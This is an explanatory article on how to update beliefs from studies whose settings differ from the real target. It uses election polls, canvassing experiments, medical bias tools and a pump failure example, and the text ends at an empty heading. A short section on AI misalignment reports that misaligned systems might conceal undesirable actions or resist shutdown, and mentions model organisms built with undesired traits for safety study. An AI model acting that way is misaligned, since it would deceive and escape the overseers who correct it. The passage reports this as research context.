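# How to update on a study whose setting differs from the real world when the direction of the correction is uncertain

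## The problem, shown with an election poll

Researchers often study a question under conditions that differ from the ones their readers care about. Psychologists test students in laboratories, economists try a programme in one district and advise a whole country, and pollsters question the people who pick up the phone. Sometimes a reader knows which way the difference pushes the result and can correct for it. Often nobody knows whether it makes the result look too good or too bad, so both the direction and the size of the correction are uncertain. An election poll is a useful first example because officials later count the votes, which shows how far off the poll was.

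### A poll at 52%

Suppose a pollster interviews about 1,100 voters and 52% of them back a candidate. The reader wants to know whether most of the electorate backs her. The *target claim* is that statement about the real world, "true support is above 50%". The *study setting* is whatever produced the 52%: the particular respondents, the method used to reach them, the question they answered, and the week they answered it.

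Chance alone moves a poll of this size by about 1.5 points either way (the standard error, √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,100)). The 52% result is therefore 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 standard errors above 50%. If the reader thought every level of support equally likely before the poll (a flat prior), a normal curve gives a 91% chance of a true majority.

That calculation assumes that the pollster drew voters at random and that they all answered truthfully. In practice, pollsters miss some groups and misjudge who will turn out. The *bias* is the error that would remain however many people the pollster interviewed in the same way. If the poll would show 53% support with unlimited interviews when true support was 51%, the bias would be 53 − 51 = +2 points and the correction −2.

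Now suppose nobody knows whether this poll overstates or understates the candidate's support. The reader can treat the bias as averaging zero, with a *bias spread* (the standard deviation of the reader's uncertainty about the bias) of 2.6 points. Independent errors add in squares, so the total error is √(1.5² + 2.6²) = 3.0 points. The 52% is now 2 / 3.0 = 0.67 standard errors above 50%, and the chance that she has a true majority falls to about 75%.

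The chance of a real majority is above 50% even though the direction of the poll's error is unknown, because only a bias above +2 points can turn a reported 52% into a real minority. A negative bias means the majority is larger than reported, and a positive bias below 2 points still leaves a majority. Ignoring sampling error, the chance is 78%, the share of a bell curve with a spread of 2.6 points that lies below +2. Including sampling error lowers it to 75%. A wider spread brings the chance closer to 50% but never all the way. Even with a spread of 10 points, which would make this a very bad poll, the chance is 58%.

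Increasing the sample to 10,000 interviews barely helps. The sampling error shrinks to 0.5 points, but with the same bias spread as before, the chance of a majority is 77%. A reader who forgot about bias would be almost certain of a majority.

### How large the extra error has been

The figure of 2.6 has a basis in past polling errors. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of the campaign, so late changes of mind explain little of the difference between polls and results. The typical miss (the root mean square error) was 3.5 points. By the paper's calculation, the margin of error that pollsters usually report for 800 respondents implies a typical miss of 1.8 points,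 so the total error was about twice the reported sampling error.

The gap varied by office. Senate polls missed by 3.7 points, where simple random sampling would give 2.0, and polls for governor missed by 3.9, where it would give 2.1. The gap was much smaller for state-level presidential polls, which missed by 2.5 points against 2.0. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time contained it for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

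Across all the races, the errors centred on roughly zero, so the polls as a whole favoured neither party. Within a single race, though, the polls tended to miss in the same direction, by an average of 2.1 points for the Senate, 2.3 for governor and 1.2 for president. The direction of this shared bias is unpredictable, so we can't correct the next poll by shifting it left or right. If such biases follow a bell curve, an average size of 2.1 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6, the number used in the example. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suspect that polling firms struggle to reach the same groups and make similar guesses about who will vote. Averaging many polls does not remove this shared bias.

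The doubling summarizes those polls and shouldn't be treated as a rule. In the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the paper, a reader objected that bias doesn't generally scale with sample size, and one of the paper's authors agreed that treating the factor of two as a general principle is problematic. The example supports the objection, since total error is 2 times sampling error with 1,100 respondents and more than 5 times with 10,000. There is stronger evidence that a gap exists. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* reports that about 23% of 10,443 polls from 1998 through 2025 missed by more than their theoretical margin of error, when 5% should have.

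### The same result in odds

For a claim that is either true or false, odds are easier to work with than percentages. A 75% chance is odds of 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. *Prior odds* are the reader's odds on the target claim before seeing the study, and *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* connects them: how probable the result is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If a result would turn up 60% of the time under a true claim and 20% of the time under a false one, the ratio is 60 / 20 = 3. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

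$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The flat prior made a majority and a minority equally likely, so the prior odds were 1 to 1. Taken at face value, the poll moved them to about 10 to 1 (91%), a likelihood ratio of 10. Allowing for the bias, it moved them to 3 to 1, a ratio of 3. The poll loses most of its force when the bias is unknown, but it is still evidence, because a worthless poll would have a ratio of 1.

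Readers who start elsewhere can use the same ratio. Someone who gave the candidate a 20% chance, odds of 1 to 4, should end at 3 to 4, or about 43%. (The 3 does depend on how belief is spread within each side. A reader who was sure the race would be within a point either way should use a smaller number, since a poll this noisy can hardly tell 51% from 49%.)

### Which way the bias goes, which way belief moves, and how far

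People often confuse these questions. In the table, the poll result is always 52%, the sampling error is 1.5 points, and the starting belief is 50%, so only the reader's belief about the bias changes.

| Average bias the reader expects | Bias spread | Chance of a true majority | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91% | rises |
| 0 | 2.6 | 75% | rises |
| 0 | 10 | 58% | rises, barely |
| −1 (poll understates support) | 2.6 | 84% | rises |
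| +1 (poll overstates support) | 2.6 | 63% | rises |
| +2 | 2.6 | 50% | stays put |
| +3 | 2.6 | 37% | falls |

The *direction of the bias* is whether the study overstates or understates the quantity. The *direction of the update* is whether the evidence should raise or lower belief in the target claim. With an expected bias of +1, the reader expects the poll to overstate the candidate's support by one point, but belief in her majority should still go up, because subtracting one point from 52% leaves a majority. So a study biased in favour of its conclusion may still support that conclusion, though less strongly than it seems to.

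The direction of the update also depends on what the reader expected. Someone who thought the candidate had 56% support should lower that estimate after seeing a poll result of 52%. The size of the change depends on the error in the poll and on how confident they were in their earlier estimate.

How far to update also depends on the spread of the possible bias. The first three rows all have an expected bias of zero and an upward update. They differ only in spread, yet they end at 91%, 75% and 58%. When the direction of a bias is unknown, the most useful thing to estimate is therefore its spread, and arguing only about direction doesn't account for it.

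### Two poor reasons for ignoring a study

"It is unrealistic" is a complaint about *external validity*, the degree to which a finding holds for other people, settings, treatments or outcomes (four categories from a standard textbook definition quoted in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*). Suppose a training scheme raises employment by 8 points among the volunteers in an experiment but would raise it by 5 points among everyone eligible. The bias is 8 − 5 = +3 points. The sign of the effect carries over even though its size doesn't, and the sign may be all a policymaker needs. *Elements of External Validity*, a methods paper for social scientists, treats generalizing the size and generalizing the sign as separate goals, and requires weaker assumptions for the sign alone.

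The complaint is common. *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences* (Falk and Heckman, 2009) describes considerable resistance to laboratory work among social scientists for this reason. But an unrealistic feature matters only if making it realistic would change the result, and the complaint doesn't show that it would. Answering a phone call at dinner time is nothing like voting in a booth, yet polls still provide information about votes.

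Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) points out that an artificial experiment can show what *can* happen, even if it rarely does, and that the artificial setting sometimes strengthens a generalization. If a mild, obviously staged insult makes people angry, a real one probably will too. Still, "unrealistic" is a stronger objection in some fields than in others. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* compared 217 pairs of laboratory and field results and found that laboratory findings from industrial and organizational psychology predicted the field most reliably, while effects from social psychology changed sign most often. Someone who raises the objection ought to say which kind of case this is.

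"It could go either way" has two meanings, which call for different responses. If it means that the bias could go either way, the second row of the table applies, and belief moves in the direction of the result, but by less than if the result were taken at face value.

It might instead mean that the *update* could go either way, because the reader can't tell whether the result supports the claim or counts against it. Suppose that on one reading the result has a 60% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and that on the other reading these figures swap. A reader who finds the two readings equally plausible gets 40% in both cases, a likelihood ratio of 1, and should not update. Any other split between the readings calls for an update. At 70% confidence in the first reading, for example, the figures become 48% and 32%, and the ratio is 1.5.

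Ignoring a study therefore amounts to claiming that its likelihood ratio is 1. With a flat prior, the poll would have that ratio only if its expected overstatement were exactly 2 points. People who dismiss a study seldom have such a number in mind, and those who accept one at face value usually have no reason to think its bias is zero.

### Why AI misalignment raises the problem

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives concealing undesirable actions and resisting shutdown as possible results. Researchers can't responsibly give a model a real opportunity to do serious harm, so much of the evidence comes from staged scenarios. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and found none with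 high external validity. They suspect that responsible research may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties, but they still argue against dismissing the evidence. These studies also have no equivalent of an election result to be checked against, so their bias spread is much harder to estimate than that of polls.

### The procedure in order

1. State the target claim precisely enough that it could turn out false, and write down the prior odds before looking at the result.
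2. List the ways in which the study setting differs from the situation that the claim is about, going through people (or systems), settings, treatments and outcomes.
3. Give each difference a direction where there is a reason for one, and a spread around zero where there isn't.
4. Turn the combined spread into a weight. For a quantity, this is how strongly the study should pull the estimate; for a yes-or-no claim, it is how far the likelihood ratio should shrink towards 1.
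5. Check that weight against past cases in which somebody later learned the truth, as with the election polls.
6. If no single probability for the bias is defensible, try a range of them and see whether the direction of the update survives across the range.
7. Report the change in belief, from which odds to which odds, in place of a verdict that the study is sound or unsound.

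## Listing the differences and giving each a direction

A claim like "canvassing reduces prejudice" is too vague to compare with a study because it doesn't specify whose prejudice, what sort of canvassing, or how long the change lasts. In *Elements of External Validity*, the political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman ask readers to name the target first, since no experiment generalizes to everything. Pescott, Boyd and colleagues (2023) make the same point about bias in *Towards a unified approach to formal "risk of bias" assessments*. A well-run trial may have no bias for its participants but a large bias when someone applies its result to a different population.

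One of Egami and Hartman's main examples is a field experiment that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran in Miami-Dade County, Florida, in 2015. Canvassers went door to door and talked to voters for about ten minutes. They encouraged a randomly chosen group of voters to take the perspective of transgender people and had a placebo conversation with the rest. The perspective-taking conversation substantially reduced transphobia, and the effect lasted three months.

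A usable target claim is that conversations like these, run by ordinary campaign groups across Florida, would leave adults there more accepting of transgender people three months later. A follow-up survey could disprove it. Few researchers specify a target claim like this. Egami and Hartman found a formal analysis of external validity in only 11% of the experimental studies that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2015 to 2019.

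### Four headings, and a mechanism for each entry

The table sorts the differences between the canvassing experiment and the real world under the four headings of external validity: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. The facts in the first column come from Egami and Hartman, but the mechanisms and directions are judgements that a better-informed reader might change.

| Heading | In the experiment | In the target claim | How the difference could matter | Likely bias |
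|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | Registered voters who answered a survey, opened the door and answered later surveys | All adults in Florida | Cooperative people may be easier to persuade | Overstates |
| Treatments | Canvassers working with an established LGBT organization, about a quarter of them transgender | Ordinary campaign groups | Less practised canvassers may persuade fewer people | Overstates |
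| Outcomes | Answers to survey questions | Attitudes in daily life | Polite answers inflate the effect, confusing questions dilute it | Unclear |
| Contexts | Miami in 2015 | All of Florida, including places with hostile advertising | Attack ads may undo the effect | Overstates |

Degtiar and Rose (2021) explain in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* that unusual participants bias a study's result only if people's likelihood of enrolling is correlated with how the treatment affects them.

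Suppose the conversation moves sociable people by 8 points and reserved people by 4, and sociable people make up three quarters of the sample but half of the target population. The study's estimate is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 points, while the true effect in the target population is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 points, so the bias is +1 point. If the conversation moved everybody by 6 points, the bias would be zero whatever the mix of people in the sample.

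Each entry needs a mechanism, a direction and a size. Sometimes the size can be estimated from the study's own data. Egami and Hartman reweighted the Miami sample to match Florida's adults on age, sex, race, ideology, religiosity and party. The estimated effects hardly changed at any of the four follow-up surveys, though their standard errors grew. That makes a large bias from those six characteristics unlikely, but a difference nobody measured, such as interest in politics, could still bias the result. They also split the results by canvasser and found positive effects for both transgender and other canvassers. This is some evidence that the effect doesn't require a transgender canvasser, but it doesn't show how much the effect depends on the canvassers' skill.

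Reweighting works only for features that vary inside the study. If an experiment on voter turnout covers both safe and competitive districts, the researcher can compare them and adjust the mix. An experiment in one safe district has no data on competitive ones, so the size of the correction has to come from outside knowledge. Egami and Hartman use this distinction to separate population problems from context problems. A reader assigning spreads will usually need wider ones for differences in context.

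### How medical reviewers record the direction

Medical reviewers use the ROBINS-I tool to judge studies without randomized treatment. In *Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies of Interventions (ROBINS-I)*, Sterne, Higgins and colleagues (2016) ask reviewers to first describe a *target trial*, a flawless randomized trial of the same treatments on the same participants. The trial can be imaginary. In *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study*, Sterne, Hernán and colleagues (2024) give the example of randomizing people to smoke, which would be unethical but is easy to describe.

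The reviewer then works through seven sources of bias:

- confounding (something that predicts the outcome also influences who gets the treatment)
- selection of participants
- misclassified treatments
- departures from the intended treatment
- missing data
- measurement of outcomes
- selective reporting

For each one, the reviewer judges how serious the risk is and can also predict the direction of the bias. *Interventions directed at men for preventing intimate partner violence*, a review protocol that uses the tool, lists the possible answers: favours the experimental treatment, favours the comparator, towards the null, away from the null, unpredictable, or not applicable.

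"Towards the null" means that the study makes any effect, good or bad, look smaller. Mislabelling who took a treatment usually does this. Suppose a drug lowers a risk by 10 points, but a fifth of the people recorded as taking it didn't, and a fifth of those recorded as not taking it did. This mixing shrinks the measured difference to (0.8 − 0.2) × 10 = 6 points. A reader who finds a benefit in such a study has reason to think the real benefit is larger.

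Reviewers can leave out the direction of a bias. Slides from EFSA, the European Food Safety Authority, put "predict direction of bias" in brackets between the separate judgements and the overall judgement. Reviewers who do record a direction may still not record a size. *Implementation research on osteoarthritis in Asia*, for example, rates all three of its non-randomized studies at serious risk of bias in favour of the treatment, but its tables don't give the size of the bias. A reader can't tell from "serious, favours intervention" whether to subtract a tenth of the effect or all of it.

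ROBINS-I defines bias more narrowly than this report did earlier for polls and canvassing experiments. Its target trial uses the study's own participants, so its definition leaves out any gap between them and the people the reader cares about. A reader who borrows a ROBINS-I rating therefore needs to add the differences in population, treatment, outcome and context. *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* reports that reviewers often misapply the tool, so some ratings also need checking. The ROBINS-I development group's *ROBINS-I V2* (2024) added algorithms that work from the reviewer's answers.

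### When every difference makes success harder

When every difference on the list makes success harder in the study than in reality, each bias is negative or zero, so correcting for it strengthens a positive result or leaves it unchanged. This is an argument *a fortiori* ("with stronger reason"), like expecting a lock that holds against professional burglars with all night to work to hold against an amateur in a hurry. AI safety researchers can reason this way from *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given an undesired trait for study, if the trait is at least as hard to remove as any that would arise naturally.

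Broockman and Kalla did something close to this for one row of the table. In the third follow-up survey, they showed each person an attack ad from a recent campaign elsewhere, then immediately asked again about a local law against discrimination. Support fell, but it stayed higher among people who had taken part in the perspective-taking conversation. An ad seen moments before the question probably lowers support more than one seen days earlier, so an effect that persists after it should also persist after ordinary advertising.

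When Egami and Hartman analysed these answers together with those from the fourth survey, the effect was positive and statistically significant each time. After they reweighted the sample to match all the registered voters on the original list, the estimates were still positive, but none was significant. The hard test on advertising did not correct for the cooperative sample, which probably made success easier, and one difference in that direction can be enough to invalidate an a fortiori argument.

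Before relying on a list of differences, a reader should check that it includes every difference big enough to matter. For a lock tested indoors, the list should include weather, because the lock may rust outside. Each direction also needs support, ideally from a study that varied the difficulty and found less success as conditions got harsher. Without that support, calling the test "harder" may just be a guess based on how it feels to its designer.

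The harsh condition might even cause the success. An attack ad crude enough to offend viewers could increase sympathy for transgender people, and that gain would disappear with a milder ad. Also, if a positive estimate could easily be due to chance, the difficulty of the test doesn't make it more reliable.

A reader also learns most from success in a hard setting or failure in an easy one. Suppose a treatment that works in reality passes a hard test 40% of the time, and one that doesn't work passes 5% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 40 / 5 = 8, which is strong support, and a failure has a ratio of 60 / 95 = 0.63, which is weak evidence against. In an easy test, with pass rates of 95% and 40%, a pass has a ratio of 95 / 40 = 2.4 and a failure has a ratio of 5 / 60 = 0.08.

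### Adding up biases that point different ways

Most lists are mixed. Take a study that finds an effect of 4 points, with a sample so large that chance hardly matters, and three differences from the target:

| Difference | Expected bias | Spread | Spread squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants are unusually willing | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment is weaker than the real one | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome measure is unfamiliar | 0 | 2 | 4 |
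| Net, if independent | −1 | √6 = 2.4 | 6 |

The expected biases add up to 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. The combined spread is the square root of the sum of the squared spreads, as it was for the poll, which gives 2.4. If the net bias follows a bell curve, there is about a 66% chance that it is below zero and the study understates the effect, and about a one in three chance that the study overstates it.

The reader can be much more confident about the direction of the effect itself. Subtracting a bias of −1 from a result of 4 gives a best estimate of 5 points, with a spread of 2.4. With no other evidence, the chance of a positive effect is then about 98%. As with the poll, only a large positive bias (here above +4) could reverse the conclusion.

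The table also shows where more research would help. The unfamiliar outcome measure has no expected direction but accounts for four of the six units of squared spread. Halving its spread would raise the chance of a negative net bias from 66% to 72%. Confirming that the first bias is exactly +2, as expected, would raise that chance only to 67%.

All this assumes that the biases are independent. They often share a cause. People who sit through several surveys to please a researcher may be easier to persuade *and* more inclined to give polite answers. If one of those biases is larger than expected, the other probably is too. For two biases with spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the combined spread is

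$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2\rho s_1 s_2}$$

and each further pair adds a term of the same kind. The expected net bias stays at −1 whatever the correlations. If every pair in the example has a correlation of 0.5, the spread rises from 2.4 to 3.3. With perfect correlation it reaches 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, the chance of a negative net bias drops to 60%, and the chance of a positive effect drops from 98% to 89%. Negative correlations do the opposite, because the errors partly cancel.

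Studies can also share errors, as the polls did. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) notes that pooled estimates from published studies differ from large preregistered replications in a consistent direction. Corrections for separate differences can't always be added together, either. If a weak treatment works only on willing participants, the treatment's strength and the participants' willingness interact, and the reader should estimate their joint effect.

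### Testing whether the sign survives

Researchers can also vary the conditions on purpose and see whether the effect stays positive. Egami and Hartman call the goal *sign-generalization*. It relies on the *range assumption* that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest effects under the conditions studied. In an experiment on fear and dissent in Zimbabwe, Lauren Young couldn't safely measure attendance at opposition meetings, so she asked about hypothetical acts with a range of risks and offered people a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. The assumption fails if fear affects real, dangerous dissent far less than it affects any of those measures.

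Choosing the conditions therefore takes some knowledge of direction, because the researcher needs at least one condition where the effect should be smaller than in the target and one where it should be larger. To show only that the effect in the target is positive, the first condition is enough. If the effect is positive there, it's also positive in the target, by the same a fortiori argument.

Egami and Hartman then test how many of the conditions show a positive effect. The test uses one-sided p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if there were no positive effect. With three outcomes, their worked example goes like this:

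1. Calculate a p-value for each outcome: 0.04, 0.01 and 0.06.
2. Put them in order: 0.01, 0.04, 0.06.
3. Multiply the smallest by 3, the next by 2 and the last by 1, which gives 0.03, 0.08 and 0.06.
4. If a value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match. The list becomes 0.03, 0.08, 0.08.
5. Read off the answers. The first value tests whether at least one effect is positive, the second at least two, the third all three.

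At the usual 5% threshold, only the first passes, so the data support a positive effect on at least one outcome and leave the others undecided. Researchers can report the whole list, so they don't have to choose in advance how many outcomes should pass.

Egami and Hartman applied the test to Martin Bisgaard's experiments on partisan reasoning. Bisgaard gave people in the United States and Denmark good or bad economic news and measured whether they held the government responsible. His theory predicted that good news would make supporters of the governing party hold the government more responsible and opposition supporters hold it less responsible. Egami and Hartman tested each prediction on 12 estimates, which came from four experiments and different outcomes. The prediction about opposition supporters passed on 11 estimates, and the prediction about government supporters passed on 8. Most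 of the failures were in Denmark, where weaker polarization was a reason to expect smaller effects.

"Eight of twelve" is weaker support for a positive effect in a new country than it may look. The range assumption guarantees a positive effect there only if all 12 effects are positive. With eight, the new country could resemble one of the other four, whose effects aren't necessarily negative but may have too little data to tell. Adding conditions makes the range assumption easier to believe, but it often leaves fewer participants in each condition. Egami and Hartman would still prioritize having enough variety among the conditions, because researchers have other ways to reduce noise.

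### What agreement between studies requires

Suppose a city study compares 10 milligrams of a drug with no drug and finds a benefit of 5 points. A rural study compares 50 milligrams with no drug and finds a harm of 1 point. At 10 milligrams, the rural study would have found a benefit of 3 points, so the drug still works in the countryside at that dose. Of the 6-point gap between the studies, 2 points come from the setting and 4 from the dose.

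Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, separate these two parts from each other and from chance. A treatment has *sign-congruent external validity* when the same design would give effects of the same sign in different settings. The 10-milligram dose has this property across the city and the countryside. To check for it, researchers need *harmonized* studies, which compare the same conditions and measure the outcome the same way. The true effects in harmonized studies share a sign exactly when the treatment has sign-congruent external validity.

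When studies aren't harmonized, their true effects can differ in sign even though the treatment works everywhere, or agree in sign even though it doesn't. Adding studies reduces random error, but Slough and Tyson prove that it can never shrink the set of cases in which differences in design alone change the sign. They recommend first running the same design in new settings, then different designs in one setting, and only then varying both.

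This is in tension with Egami and Hartman's test, which deliberately mixes treatments and outcomes, but the two can be reconciled because they answer different questions. Under the range assumption, agreement across mixed designs supports a claim about the target. If the studies disagree, they have to be harmonized before the reader can tell whether the setting or the design is responsible. Slough and Tyson's theorem also concerns what designs *guarantee*, not how often unharmonized studies mislead in practice. Estimating that requires past records of sign agreement, such as the laboratory and field comparisons mentioned earlier. Slough and Tyson concede that harmonization may be extremely difficult or even impossible in some settings.

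Slough and Tyson also argue that differences in design and setting are not random draws from some convenient distribution. This is a good reason to doubt an analyst who expects such differences to average out over many studies. It doesn't seem to undermine the netting calculation, because a bias spread describes how unsure a reader is about one fixed but unknown bias. Slough and Tyson's model leaves out the analyst's own uncertainty about the treatment.

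### Two ways to get the list wrong

A study with ten caveats can be less uncertain than a study with one, though people often judge studies by the number of caveats. Suppose each of the ten has a spread of 0.3 points and the single caveat has a spread of 3. If the ten are independent, their combined spread is √10 × 0.3 ≈ 0.95 points, less than a third of the single caveat's. Even if they all moved together, their combined spread would only equal it. A long limitations section may just mean that the researchers were careful.

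It's also easy to list only the differences that point one way. In the netting example, a critic who mentions only the willing participants would subtract 2 points and estimate the effect at 2, while a supporter who mentions only the weak treatment would add 3 and estimate it at 7. Both corrections have a real mechanism and a reasonable size, and each person would claim a spread of just 1 point. The full list gives an estimate of 5 points with a spread of 2.4.

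The canvassing table has the same fault, since three of its four rows are marked "overstates" and none is marked "understates". But at least one feature of the experiment made the measured effect smaller. Egami and Hartman mention in a footnote that the questions on the discrimination law in the first two follow-up surveys didn't define "transgender" for the control group.

Writing the list before seeing the result helps, because nobody yet knows which differences would be convenient. In ROBINS-I, Sterne and colleagues similarly tell reviewers to name the important confounders in their protocol. If the result is already known, the reader can look for a difference that would push the other way for each one on the list. Someone who disliked the result would be a good person to ask for these opposing differences.

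## Updating an estimate when the bias could go either way

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a new infusion pump (a machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate) will fail in ordinary use. In the manufacturer's laboratory tests, the pump failed in 0.1% of runs. Trained technicians operated it, which probably makes the figure too low, but they also ran it at top speed for days on end, which probably makes it too high. The hospital's engineer adds up the likely effects of the differences between the tests and ordinary use, and gets a net bias centred on zero with a wide spread. How far should she move her estimate toward 0.1%?

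### Six ways a study can relate to its target

The answer depends on how she thinks the bench rate and the hospital rate are related. *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation* (Spiegelhalter, 2004) lists six ways past data could relate to a quantity of current interest.

| Relation | What the engineer assumes | What happens to her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The two rates have nothing to do with each other | It stays put |
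| Exchangeable | Both rates come from one family of similar rates | It moves part of the way, further if the family is tight |
| Potentially biased | The bench rate is the hospital rate plus a bias | It moves part of the way, less if the bias is very uncertain |
| Equal but discounted | The rates are the same, but a bench run counts as a fraction of a real one | It moves as if the test had been smaller |
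| Functionally dependent | The hospital rate follows by calculation from rates that the bench test measured | She does the calculation |
| Equal | The rates are the same | She pools the bench runs with any hospital data |

Functional dependence is common in medicine. For example, if no trial has compared a new drug with a placebo, researchers can estimate its effect by adding its advantage over an older drug to the older drug's advantage over a placebo.

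Discounting is simple, but it has two problems. Spiegelhalter cites an analysis that counted a trial of 176 people as if it had only 10, and reports a strong objection from Eddy, Hasselblad and Shachter that the discount has no operational meaning, so nobody can say what the right fraction is. The second problem arises when the worry is bias. If the engineer counts each bench run as a tenth of a run, a million runs still count as 100,000, which is enough to outweigh whatever she believed before, even if the bench makes the pump look better than it is in every run.

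The exchangeable relation is closer to what she needs. If each rate varies around the family average with a standard deviation of τ, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of √2 × τ and can go in either direction, which amounts to a bias centred on zero. But this relation can't account for a reason to think that the bench result is too low. The bias relation can, so she can use it whether or not she knows the direction. Spiegelhalter warns that models of this kind are potentially controversial and need careful sensitivity analysis.

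### The bias model

Under the bias relation, a result has three parts:

$$\text{result} = \text{target} + \text{bias} + \text{sampling error}$$

Before seeing the result $y$, the reader expects the target to be $m$, with variance $P$ (the spread squared), and the bias to be $\beta$, with variance $B$. Sampling error averages zero and has variance $S$. So she expects a result of $m + \beta$, and her surprise at the actual result is $y - \beta - m$.

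That surprise has three possible sources. The target may differ from what she expected, the bias may differ from its average, or chance may have intervened. If all three are independent and follow bell curves, her best guess is that each source contributed to the surprise in proportion to its variance. Only the first concerns the target, so her new estimate is

$$m + w\,(y - \beta - m), \qquad w = \frac{P}{P + B + S}$$

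and her remaining variance is $P(1 - w)$. The direction of the bias enters only through $\beta$, which is zero when she has no idea which way it goes. Her uncertainty about the bias enters only through $B$, in the weight. Spiegelhalter mentions an early use of the zero-centred version by Pocock, who in 1976 added a group of past patients to the control group of a new trial.

The political scientists Gerber, Green and Kaplan (2009) drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula in *The illusion of learning from observational research*. They used a randomized experiment as the prior and asked what an observational study could add. As $B$ grows without limit, $w$ falls to zero, so an observational study with a completely unknown bias adds nothing, however large it is.

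Achen, in *RCTs versus Observational Research*, calls the mathematics unimpeachable but objects that it allows for bias only in the observational study. An experiment on turnout in a Michigan Republican primary also has an unknown bias when it is used to estimate effects on Democrats in a Louisiana general election. Suppose the experiment has a sampling error of 2 points, and the observational study has a sampling error of 0.5 and a bias spread of 2. The observational study then gets a weight of 4 / (4 + 0.25 + 4) = 0.48. If the experiment also has a bias spread of 2 because its setting differs from the target, that weight rises to 8 / (8 + 0.25 + 4) = 0.65. Achen points out that someone who assumed unlimited uncertainty about the experiment's bias and none about the observational study's could "prove" that experiments teach us nothing.

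An unlimited bias spread is also very implausible. The engineer may not know whether the bench rate is too high or too low, but she would be astonished if it were off by a factor of a million.

### The pump, worked through

Failure rates can differ by factors of ten or a hundred, so the engineer works in base-10 logarithms, where 1% is −2, 0.1% is −3, and one unit is a factor of ten. From experience with other pumps, she starts with a median of 1% and a spread of 0.5, which gives about a two-thirds probability that the rate is between 0.3% and 3%. The bench result is 0.1%, or −3, with a sampling error of 0.2, roughly what 5 failures in 5,000 runs would give. She thinks the bench could easily be off by a factor of ten either way, so she sets the spread of the bias to 1.0.

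1. The surprise is −3 − (−2) = −1.
2. The weight is 0.5² / (0.5² + 1.0² + 0.2²) = 0.25 / 1.29 = 0.19.
3. The new centre is −2 − 0.19 = −2.19, which is a median of 0.64%.
4. The new spread is √(0.25 × 0.81) = 0.45.

A result that was a tenth of what she expected lowered her median by about a third and left her nearly as uncertain as before. As with the poll, a bigger sample would hardly help. The table shows the same calculation for other bias spreads, both with her sample and with so many runs on the same bench that sampling error disappears.

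| Bias spread | Weight | New median | New median with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 (a factor of 3) | 0.46 | 0.34% | 0.32% |
| 1.0 (a factor of 10) | 0.19 | 0.64% | 0.63% |
| 2.0 (a factor of 100) | 0.06 | 0.87% | 0.87% |

She can get the bias spread from past comparisons of bench and hospital rates if they exist, and from informed opinion if they don't.

The calculation also requires her starting estimate to be independent of the bias. If her 1% came from earlier tests on the same bench, both figures share whatever bias the bench has, and she should start again from what she knew without either figure.

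### What repetition can teach

Testing in five laboratories reduces uncertainty more than repeating the test five times in one. Suppose five laboratories each test the pump with their own equipment and habits, and the average result is again 0.1%. If their biases are independent, the variance of the average is (1.0 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.208, the weight rises to 0.25 / 0.458 = 0.55, and the median falls to 0.28%. Unlimited repetition in one laboratory could not reduce the variance below 1.0, because every test would share that laboratory's bias.

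But laboratories, like pollsters, may share a bias, because they follow the same standards and buy the same test rigs. If half of the bias variance is common to all five, the median falls only to 0.51%, and even unlimited laboratories would not bring it below 0.46%.

The engineer's expected bias of zero reflects only that she doesn't know which way the bias goes. The results from a hundred laboratories might all be too low for a reason she hasn't thought of, so their errors wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

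Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, combine one unbiased experiment with a growing number of observational studies of the same effect. If the biases average zero across studies, the error of the combined estimate shrinks towards zero, even when the analyst has to estimate from the studies how widely the biases vary. But Wu and colleagues don't find it credible that the biases average zero. When they drop that assumption and let the analyst estimate the average bias as well, the combined estimate reverts to the experiment's own result.

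Suppose the experiment finds an effect of 2, and a hundred observational studies average 5. A bias of 3 shared by the observational studies would fully explain the gap, and nothing in the data counts against it. Yet the analyst's calculated uncertainty still shrinks as studies accumulate, so she becomes more confident in the experiment without having learned anything about the effect. Wu and colleagues address this by adding studies of treatments whose true effect is already known, which reveal the biases directly.

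A cleverer analysis of the same data cannot fully replace knowledge of the bias either. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, show that an analyst who knew the size of the bias would pool the trial with the observational data when the bias was below a certain threshold and use the trial alone when it was above. They construct an estimate that does nearly as well without that knowledge, but they prove that the same is generally impossible for confidence intervals. An analyst who wants a substantially shorter interval that stays valid whatever the bias needs strong prior knowledge of the bias from outside the data.

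### The median stays put while the expected harm rises

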